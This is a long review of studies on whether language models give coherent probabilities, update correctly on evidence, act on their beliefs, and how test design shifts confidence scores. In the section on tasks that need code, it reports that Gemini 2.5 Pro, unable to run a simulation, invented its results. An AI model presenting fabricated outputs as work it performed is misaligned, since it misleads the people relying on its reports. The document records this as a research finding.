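The choice of questions also limits what the result shows. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises ForecastBench for including questions about chess ratings and Metaculus for including questions about podcast rankings. Good Judgment notes that even some market questions, such as whether a month will be the warmest on record, depend mostly on looking up data. Parity on these questions doesn't show that models would also reach parity on the rare, poorly documented events that governments and companies often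 need forecasts for.

Some tests can be run before the outcomes are known. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use unresolved ForecastBench questions to check whether a model's probabilities for related events are consistent with one another.

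## Do a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability?

Testers can check whether a model's probabilities are coherent, meaning consistent with one another, without knowing any outcomes. For example, if a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of not winning it, the probabilities are incoherent because they add up to more than 100%. Language models often break the rules of probability when testers ask related questions in separate conversations, but much less often within a single conversation. The most coherent models of autumn 2026 came close to obeying the rules even across separate conversations, at least when the prompt contained all the evidence.

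### Three rules and a losing bet

Most tests check one or more of these rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.
- A broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one. A share price that falls below $140 has also fallen below $150, so a fall below $150 can't be less likely.
- Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

The classic argument for these rules is about betting. Suppose an agent treats its probability for an event as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. An agent that gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite will pay a total of 1.10 for the two tickets. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.10 whatever happens. If the two probabilities add up to only 0.90, someone can buy both tickets from the agent, and the agent again loses 0.10. A set of bets that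 guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities exactly when they are incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability.

The same argument works for the other rules. Filbry and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that it would close below $140. An agent with these probabilities would sell a $150 ticket for 0.80 and buy a $140 ticket for 0.90, a net cost of 0.10. If the price closes below $140, both tickets pay and cancel out. If it never closes below $150, neither pays. If its lowest close is in between, the agent loses another 1 on the ticket it sold.

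### Early tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. For each pair, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, of B and of various combinations. They then put the answers into formulas that should equal zero, such as:

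P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

All four models broke the rules in much the same way people do. The more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the results were from zero. Larger models deviated less.

One explanation is that something pulls every answer towards 50%. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities for the three terms are 20%, 10% and 30%, which satisfy the formula, but each answer moves a fifth of the way to 50%. The model then states 26%, 18% and 34%, and the formula gives 10 percentage points instead of zero. Zhu and Griffiths favour an account of this kind, though only as a conjecture. If it is right, a model can have coherent underlying probabilities and still state incoherent ones.

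### Does inconsistency predict forecasting errors?

Coherence is especially useful for judging forecasts about the distant future, because testers don't have to wait for the outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks and ran them on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, asking each question separately. They allowed for small variations by counting a check as failed only if the inconsistency was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Even so, o1-mini failed the check on events and their opposites for 58% of questions from forecasting platforms and 52% of questions based on news articles.

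They also tested whether less consistent forecasters were less accurate, using questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The table shows correlations between inconsistency and Brier score, where a positive figure means that less consistent forecasters did worse. For comparison, the last row gives the correlation for errors on the MMLU exam questions.

| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
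|---|---|---|
| Chance of A and B = chance of A × chance of B given A | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the simplest check failed to predict it on one of them. All ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. Much of the correlation may therefore exist because better models are better at most things, as Paleka and colleagues partly acknowledge.

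They then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by generating related questions and adjusting the forecasts to be consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a stronger link between coherence and accuracy. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 events about a share's next-day return, with each event in a separate session. They measured incoherence as the largest profit per unit staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. They prove that making the probabilities coherent requires changing at least one of them by at least this amount, and that none has to change by more. The measure averaged 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for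 Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings on coherence and on Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models' training data may have included the outcomes.

### Separate conversations and shared ones

Filbry and colleagues compared models' answers when each question came in a new chat with their answers when related questions came one after another in the same chat, where the model could see its earlier answers. They wrote 30 scenarios based on ForecastBench questions, ten for each of the three rules, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. For the rule about broader and narrower events, each scenario had six thresholds, such as six possible prices for Nvidia shares.

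When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half the scenarios. For example, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, which adds up to 123%. Within a single chat, violations fell for all three models, to three scenarios in 30 for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma. These rates are imprecise because there were so few scenarios, and three violations in 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%.

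Andrews and Sarkar found the same contrast on a larger scale. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared.

### Do models hold stable beliefs?

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a lasting representation shared across separate conversations. The evidence that they can apply the rules is good. A model that has just given a blockade a 35% chance only has to subtract to get 65% for no blockade. But the correct subtraction is little evidence of where the 35% came from, because a model could pass by picking its first number at random and filling in the others correctly.

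The second part is less certain, because violations across chats can have other causes:

- Random variation. The researchers let the models' answers vary and counted any deviation as a violation, however small. Suppose a model answers either 50% or 55%, with equal chances, every time it gets a certain question. Two answers to that same question would differ half the time, so the model would fail half of the tests that compare two descriptions.
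- Loose wording. Some of the paired descriptions differ in meaning. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, and a share price can dip under $100 during the day without closing below it.
- The way testers obtain the probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B about 480 pairs of statements and their negations. The probabilities in a pair should add up to 1. On average, they fell short by 0.26 when the researchers used token probabilities, but exceeded 1 by 0.05 when the model stated its probabilities as numbers. Since the two methods gave errors in opposite directions, at least part of the incoherence came from the measurement.

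Random variation can't explain all of the incoherence. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The sums of its paired probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.064, about five times what variation between repeated answers would produce. In the stock-return experiment, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, and averaging the repeats made its answers only slightly more coherent.

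Models may not need a shared conversation to be coherent, however. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models problems that included all the relevant evidence, then asked related questions in separate calls. In one problem, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how accurate each has been in the past. The separate questions ask how likely the plant is to close, how likely it is that one source, the Gazette, is careful rather than careless, and how likely closure would be in each case. The correct answers fit together like this:

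0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

There is a 25.8% chance that the Gazette is careful. The chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance of closure is 30.7%. Across 90 such problems, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the totals implied by their other answers by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively.

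These two models had no access to their earlier answers, so their coherence must have come from drawing similar conclusions from the same evidence each time. Filbry and colleagues tested older models and gave them no evidence, so those models had to rely on what they had learned in training. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models would be equally coherent about elections or wars.

Other models did worse. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish unstable answers from lasting contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally inconsistent on average, but GLM's inconsistencies mostly appeared in some wordings and not others, while more of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Persistent contradictions are more serious because asking again and averaging the answers won't remove them.

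What counts as a model's belief is also a philosophical question. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) define the strength of a model's belief by its internal next-token probabilities, and argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. On that definition, two contradictory stated numbers do not by themselves show that the model has contradictory beliefs.

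### What is coherence worth?

Coherent probabilities can be badly wrong, like those of the forecaster who expects rain every day in a desert. It is also coherent to be certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, an example from Andrews and Sarkar. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies all three rules above.

A model's confidence can also look coherent merely because it is almost always near 100%. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared a Qwen reasoning model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, when given the answer to the first. They reasoned that the second step is easier, so confidence in it should be at least as high. The model's stated confidence broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%. Confidence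 based on answer agreement broke the rule on 31%.

The 31% probably overstates the incoherence, because coherent beliefs can break the rule. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a writer was born in France, and so 90% sure that the capital of the writer's native country is Paris. If the writer was actually born in Burkina Faso, the second step is to name the capital of Burkina Faso, and the model may be only 40% sure of that. Matta and colleagues would count this as a violation, even though the model's beliefs are mistaken but coherent.

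The case for coherence is that incoherent probabilities can't all be right. If a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite, at least one of the figures must be wrong by 0.05 or more. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. In this example, 0.55 and 0.45 do better whatever happens:

| Outcome | Squared errors of 0.6 and 0.5, added | Squared errors of 0.55 and 0.45, added |
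|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The improvement is guaranteed but tiny, and it applies only to the two forecasts taken together. If the event happens, lowering its probability from 0.6 to 0.55 makes that forecast worse. This may help explain why Paleka and colleagues did not reliably improve accuracy by making forecasts consistent.

Inconsistency is more useful as a warning of error. In all seven models that Potash tested, direct answers that clashed strongly with the model's other answers had average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those that agreed closely, although the two most coherent models had only six strong clashes combined. This is partly arithmetic, since two conflicting estimates can't both be close to the truth. A clash doesn't show which estimate to discard. When answers clashed, the total implied by the other answers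 was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

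## Do models revise and act on probabilities correctly as evidence arrives?

Recent reasoning models adjust their probabilities almost perfectly to new evidence when a problem supplies all the necessary numbers. Models that answer without reasoning often adjust too much or too little, and in simple games they tend to choose worse actions than their own beliefs would justify.

### Bayes' rule and the coin

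Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior, P(H | E), is its probability after the evidence. The likelihood, P(E | H), is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

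Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the start. The coin then lands heads seven times in ten flips. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each possible value θ by θ⁷(1 − θ)³, the chance that a coin with that value would produce those ten flips. The average of θ under the new weights is the correct probability of heads on the next flip:

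(heads + 1) / (flips + 2) = 8/12, or about 0.67

A model that outputs 0.9 has updated too much, since that would be the right answer after eight heads in eight flips, and one that outputs 0.55 has updated too little.

The correct answer depends on the prior. Someone who expects nearly all coins to be fair should keep their estimate closer to 0.5 after the same ten flips, so a test has a single correct answer only if it specifies the prior.

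To test a model, researchers reveal the evidence piece by piece, get the model's probabilities after each piece, and compare them with the exact posterior. For the coin, the error is the difference between the two probabilities, such as 0.9 − 0.67 = 0.23. With several hypotheses, a common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across the hypotheses. It runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.

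### BayesBench

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted a psychology experiment from the 1960s. People watched chips being drawn from one of two bags with different colour mixtures and estimated, after each draw, which bag it was. The new version gives language models four tasks:

- Estimate a coin's bias from 100 flips.
- Work out which of four types a film viewer belongs to from 50 ratings, and predict the viewer's rating of another film.
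- Judge whether someone describing a conflict on Reddit was in the wrong, as the story comes out in parts.
- Judge how urgent a patient's symptoms are, when the patient may exaggerate them or play them down.

The seven models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had to pick a lettered option without reasoning first, and the researchers recorded the token probability of each letter. They also rotated the letters among the options to cancel out any preference for a particular letter.

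On the coin task, the models usually moved their probabilities in the right direction. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far. A larger model's probability might approach 100% for a coin that landed heads 75% of the time. Accuracy also depended on how many flips each message contained, even though every prompt included the running totals of heads and tails. The smallest Qwen model had an average error of 26 percentage points with one flip per message and 15 points with ten.

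The overreaction may be partly an artefact of the question. The models had to predict the next flip, and the best prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A 99% probability on the letter for heads may therefore reflect confidence that heads is the best answer, rather than an estimate that the coin lands heads 99% of the time. Post-training tends to concentrate probability on one answer in this way.

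On the film task, larger models were better at identifying the type of viewer but mostly worse at predicting the rating. The figures are total variation distances from the exact posterior, so lower is better:

| Model | Viewer type | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
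| Qwen 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer hidden facts without reliably using them in later predictions. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the exact calculation used data the models didn't have on how often each type of viewer gave the target film each number of stars. The models were given only each type's average ratings for the other 50 films, with titles and genres replaced by labels such as "Feature D". Even a model that had identified the viewer's type with certainty would have had to guess how that type rated the target film. Results were similar with real titles, which gave the models some basis for a guess. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that some gap is expected.

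The other two tasks have no exact posterior, so the models' judgments were compared with Reddit verdicts and medical urgency labels. Models gave a lower probability that a simulated poster was in the wrong when they chatted with the poster than when they read the same facts. This bias was strongest early on, and the larger models reduced it as more facts emerged. In the medical task, the best models gave about 80% probability to the patient's true way of reporting symptoms. But even when patients reported accurately, models classed between 54% and 95% of the "urgent" cases as emergencies.

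### Updating with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues ran two experiments on updating, in addition to their Dutch-book tests of coherence. In both experiments, the model chooses how to gather evidence and revises its probabilities after each result.

One test uses the game of 20 Questions, with 40 animals as targets. A question like "Does it swim?" has no agreed probability of a yes for each animal, so the researchers used the model's own probabilities for each answer and calculated the posterior they implied. This tests whether the model's updates are consistent with its other judgments, not whether it knows much about animals.

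The other, called ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins that can't have appeared in the models' training data. The model has to identify one of eight proteins by choosing among six experiments. The prompt gives the prior and the distribution of results for each protein, which is enough to calculate the exact posterior.

In one small example, four proteins are equally likely before an experiment returns a value of −1.47. The likelihood of this value is 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and practically zero for the other two. The equal priors cancel out, so the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7%. It identified the most likely protein but gave Nebulase far too much probability. With reasoning, it gave the correct 96.7% and 3.3%.

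The full experiments showed the same contrast. In both tasks, all five models without reasoning ended up giving the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian agent did. The three models that could also reason did much better with reasoning switched on. On the simple version of ProteinWorld, their posteriors were close to exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. In 20 Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or cases where a model ran out of room to finish reasoning. The models also used thousands of tokens rechecking answers that were already correct.

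The ideal agent both chose its own experiments and updated correctly, so a model could fall short of it by choosing worse experiments, by misreading the results, or both. The 30-point shortfall alone therefore does not establish that poor updating leads models to choose worse experiments, which is how Filbry and colleagues interpret it. To isolate the choice of experiments, the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to the results the model obtained and compare that posterior with the ideal agent's.

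### When the calculation needs code

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the results depend on hidden properties that influence one another. No formula gives the posterior, so it has to be estimated by simulation. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in one example, next to the researchers' own estimate:

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
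|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini correctly recognised that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and invented the results. When told not to simulate, it used a rough argument that gave two of the proteins a probability of zero. This is a serious mistake because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a working simulation and performed as well as the ideal agent over the whole experiment. Unlike Gemini, Gemma 4 31B recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation.

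Filbry and colleagues measure errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a model heavily for dismissing a hypothesis that is still plausible:

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the correct posterior for hypothesis i and qᵢ is the model's. The choice of measure matters in this example. By total variation distance, the rough argument (0.42) was better than the invented simulation (0.59). By KL divergence it was much worse, at about 4.9 against 1.1, because it gave zero to two proteins that together had a 42% chance. (These figures replace zeros with one in a million, as the researchers do, to avoid dividing by zero.)

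### Why the two studies disagree

BayesBench tested models from 2024 and made them answer with a single letter, while the best results in the later study came from 2026 models that could reason at length. Reasoning seems to matter more than age, since even the 2026 models fell at least 30 points short without it. Age also made some difference. Without reasoning, the newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

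The tasks also differ in how much judgment they require. ProteinWorld supplies every number that Bayes' rule needs, so updating is a calculation. A model reading a news story has to estimate how likely the story would be under each hypothesis, and a perfect score on ProteinWorld is little evidence that it can do this well. The evidence in 20 Questions is a bit more like ordinary evidence, and the reasoning models were less consistent there.

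Training can also improve updating. In a January 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate an assistant that follows Bayes' rule. Samanta and colleagues report that this improved the models' recommendations to users, but that the evaluation focused on whether the models made the same choices as the assistant. Two agents can recommend the same flight or film while assigning different probabilities, so agreement on choices is only indirect evidence of correct updating.

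### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Seven heads followed by three tails should lead to the same estimate for the coin as three tails followed by seven heads. Statisticians call evidence exchangeable when its order carries no information. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that language models' predictions change with the order of the examples in the prompt, even when that order should not matter. Filbry and colleagues cite work that found that models weight evidence by its position, and other work that found them to be Bayesian only on average over many orderings.

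A related test relies on the fact that a Bayesian can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. After seven heads in ten flips, the estimate is 2/3. If the next flip is heads, it will rise to 9/13, and if it is tails, it will fall to 8/13. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average out to the current one:

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3

Researchers test whether a model's average prediction stays the same when they feed it further data that it generated itself. It should, because the model learns nothing new about the world this way. This stability is called the martingale property.

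Fabian Falck and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2024. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Falck's team found violations in simple artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

Kim and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly while seeing its previous answers. In their example, its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers the model had generated independently removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. The probabilities would also settle if the model locked onto whichever answer it had given most often.

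### Facts and hearsay

A sensible reasoner gives less weight to evidence from an unreliable source. To test whether models do this, Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, introduced the same information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

Each item had a short scene description, a statement about the scene, one sentence that made the statement more likely, and one that made it less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Models gave the statement's probability before and after the new sentence was added, in separate conversations. The study covered 15 combinations of model and settings, with 120 or 240 items each.

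When the sentence was presented as fact, all 15 moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, the movement was significantly smaller for hearsay, by 2 to 9 points. The table shows the average change in probability for five of the models:

| Model | Supporting fact | Supporting hearsay | Opposing fact | Opposing hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
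| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | +16.1 | −17.3 | −17.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 discounted hearsay mainly when it counted against the statement, while OLMo 2 did so only when it counted in favour. Neither pattern has an obvious justification, since an anonymous speaker is equally reliable whichever side they support. Jhang noticed these patterns only after seeing the results and didn't test them separately.

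Hearsay also made models update in the wrong direction more often. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of updates that did so rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of some updates instead of just shrinking them, but random variation is a simpler explanation. Answers to the same prompt differed by 2.3 points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 9.6 points for the small model Qwen3 8B. When the real effect of a sentence shrinks, variation of this size will move more updates in the wrong direction.

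The study can't show whether any model updated by the right amount, because its items specify only the correct direction of the update, not the correct probability. Extreme answers also hide some updates, since a model that starts at 100% can't go higher, however strong the new evidence is.

### Choosing what to find out

A model also has to act on its probabilities. Deciding whether to answer a question is a simple case. Bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), are harder because each action brings both a reward and information.

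Suppose one machine has paid out on 60 of 100 plays and another on one of two. The coin formula gives estimated payout chances of about 60% and 50%, so with one play left, the first machine is the better choice. But there is about a 35% chance that the second machine's true rate is above 60%, so with a thousand plays left it is worth trying a few more times. A good player must balance exploring the uncertain machine against using the one it knows.

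ProteinWorld and 20 Questions test only exploration, since the model's sole task is to find the answer. The ideal agent picks the experiment it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. The strategic games in the next study test only how a model uses what it has learned. In the games with fixed opponents, the model sees the opponent's move every round whatever it does, so it never has to give up a reward to gain information.

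### From beliefs to actions in games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on a card game, a word game with a hidden impostor, and repeated two-player games. In the repeated games, both players choose A or B in each round, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from past rounds.

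To choose well, a model must combine its probabilities for the opponent's actions with the payoffs. Suppose it believes that the opponent plays A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If playing A earns 5 points against A and 2 against B, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. If playing B earns 3 points against A and 8 against B, its expected payoff is 4.5, so the model should choose B.

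The researchers measured the language models' beliefs by asking the models directly and by training probes, which are simple statistical models, to read the beliefs from the models' internal states. Probing goes beyond a behavioural test, but it helps to show where the failure occurs. The beliefs read by the probes were usually more accurate than the stated ones.

The models then made poor use of these beliefs. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best action for the belief that the probe found. The same pattern appeared with the beliefs the models stated. Llama 3.1 70B's payoffs were only 34% of the way from random play to the best possible play.

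The 95% figure overstates the problem. It compares the best action with the model's probabilities for A and B, so even a model that puts 99% on the best action counts as falling short. The 34% figure is more informative. Sobotka and colleagues report that their conclusion also holds when each model always takes its most likely action.

Much of the failure may have little to do with uncertainty. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses wrongly in those games has failed to compare two pairs of numbers. The models also favoured the letter A. They often gave the best action more than 90% when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. Swapping the labels showed that the preference was for the letter and not for the first option listed. The prompt also told models to reply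 with only a letter, so they could not write out the calculation.

Stating the belief in the prompt reduced the letter bias and changed the models' actions considerably, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

### Updating over many rounds

Sobotka and colleagues also checked how the models' beliefs changed from round to round. With two possible types of opponent, Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

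new odds = old odds × (likelihood under type 1 / likelihood under type 2)

If the first type plays A 80% of the time and the second 40%, seeing A should double the odds of the first type. The researchers compared the actual changes in log odds with the correct ones. The correlation between the two shows whether large updates occur where they should, but not whether they are the right size, because a model that made every update half the correct size would still have a correlation of 1. The slope of the relation measures size and should be 1.

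The correlation for beliefs read by the probes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope started near 1 and then dropped, so the model increasingly underreacted to new evidence.

BayesBench found the opposite in larger models, but it measured the probability of a prediction, while the game study tracked beliefs about a hidden type. Together, the two studies do not support a general claim that language models overreact or underreact to evidence.

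Newer models may act on their beliefs more reliably. GPT-5.4 mini mostly acted in line with its beliefs in games with two actions, but did so less consistently in games with three.

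## How much do the results depend on how the test is run?

Two competent teams testing the same models would probably agree on broad findings, such as a model being badly overconfident on hard questions. They could easily disagree about which confidence signal works best, or which of two similar models is better calibrated, because those results can depend on the prompt, the answer key, how answers are marked, how refusals are treated, and chance.

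### The same answers with different confidence scores

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed how they measured its confidence. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which gives 20 combinations. The main experiment had three steps:

1. The model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. The researchers marked the guess, then kept the guess, the stated probability and the mark unchanged.
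2. They placed the same guess after different prompts and read the probabilities of its tokens each time. This is possible because software can calculate how likely a model is to write any given text, including text it wouldn't have chosen.
3. For each prompt, they compared this token confidence with the stated confidence.

One prompt was the original request for a guess and a probability. Another was just the question followed by "Answer:". These are the averages over the 20 combinations:

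| Measure | Bare question | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average token confidence | 15% | 73% |
| ECE of token confidence | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC of token confidence | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

With the bare question, stated confidence was better than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but with the original prompt it was worse, even though none of the answers had changed.

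The average ECE of token confidence was nearly the same with the bare question and the original prompt because large changes cancelled out. Token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and too high in all 20 with the original prompt. The gap in ECE between stated and token confidence changed by an average of 0.287, almost as much as its average size with the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, switching prompts changed which of the two had the lower ECE.

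The likely reason is that a chatbot given a bare question tends to reply in a full sentence. If it would normally begin "The third president was", it gives "Thomas" a low probability as the first word, even if it is confident that the answer is Jefferson. An instruction to give only a short answer removed most of the effect. Switching between that prompt and the original one changed the ECE gap by only 0.113 and did not clearly change which signal was better. So the results of two teams using sensible prompts would differ less than the headline figure suggests.

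Kim and Kang found the same shift in larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but they didn't test closed models or models that reason before answering. If a model will use token confidence to decide whether to give an answer, they recommend reading that confidence after the prompt that produced the answer. Not all published comparisons do this, and some don't state which prompt they used.

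### Does confidence follow the meaning or the wording?

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three further tests of a confidence score:

- Robustness: confidence in an answer should stay the same when the prompt changes but its meaning doesn't.
- Stability: answers with the same meaning, such as "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson", should get the same confidence.
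- Sensitivity: answers with different meanings should get different confidence.

Robustness and stability are each 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence scores. Sensitivity is how much further apart the confidence scores are between the most and least common answers to each question than among different wordings of the most common answer.

A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why calibration and discrimination are not enough. They invented a confidence score that depends only on how hard the question is. Its ECE of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 both look good, but its sensitivity was zero because it would assign the same confidence to "Jefferson" and "Monroe" as answers to the same question.

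They then tested five ways of measuring confidence on nine models. P(True) had the highest AUROC, but it changed considerably with the prompt. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether answers were right, had the best Brier score, but its scores were less sensitive to changes in meaning than random numbers were. Stated confidence was the least robust. GPT-4o's confidence in one answer about a children's television series ranged from 5% to 95% across seven prompts. Some of those prompts changed the scale as well as the wording, for instance from percentages to phrases such as "almost certain".

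Sensitivity helps detect a confidence score that doesn't depend on the answer, but a higher value is not always better. The measure doesn't account for whether answers are correct, so a model gets as much credit for raising its confidence in a wrong answer as for lowering it. Low sensitivity can also be appropriate, because 5% confidence may be right for two different wrong answers.

Kim and Kang found a similar weakness when they gave models answers to rate. On trivia questions, stated confidence was 11 percentage points higher for a correct answer in its standard form than for the same answer in another accepted form. Across all four question sets, confidence was only about 6 points higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones.

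The effect of wording may be smaller in newer models. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to rate the same 99 answers using differently worded but equivalent prompts. Confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A user who relied only on answers above 80% would therefore accept or reject some answers depending on which prompt was used.

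### How to score tied answers

Chatbots give many answers exactly the same confidence, so testers have to decide how to handle ties. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, show that this decision can reverse a ranking. They asked Qwen3-32B to classify texts, for example by whether a film review was positive. On the film reviews, it stated only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% more than half the time.

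Merdjanovska and colleagues examined the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected, a score where higher is better. With few distinct confidence values, the curve has only a few points, and testers must choose how to connect them. Many use straight lines, but Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, which keep accuracy at its previous level until the next available threshold.

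The two models from the section on scores show how much this matters. Both answer six of ten questions correctly, but the example model uses two confidence levels and the other uses only one. By convention, accuracy counts as 100% once a model has rejected every answer.

| Method | Example model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Steps | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Breaking ties at random | 0.73 | 0.60 |

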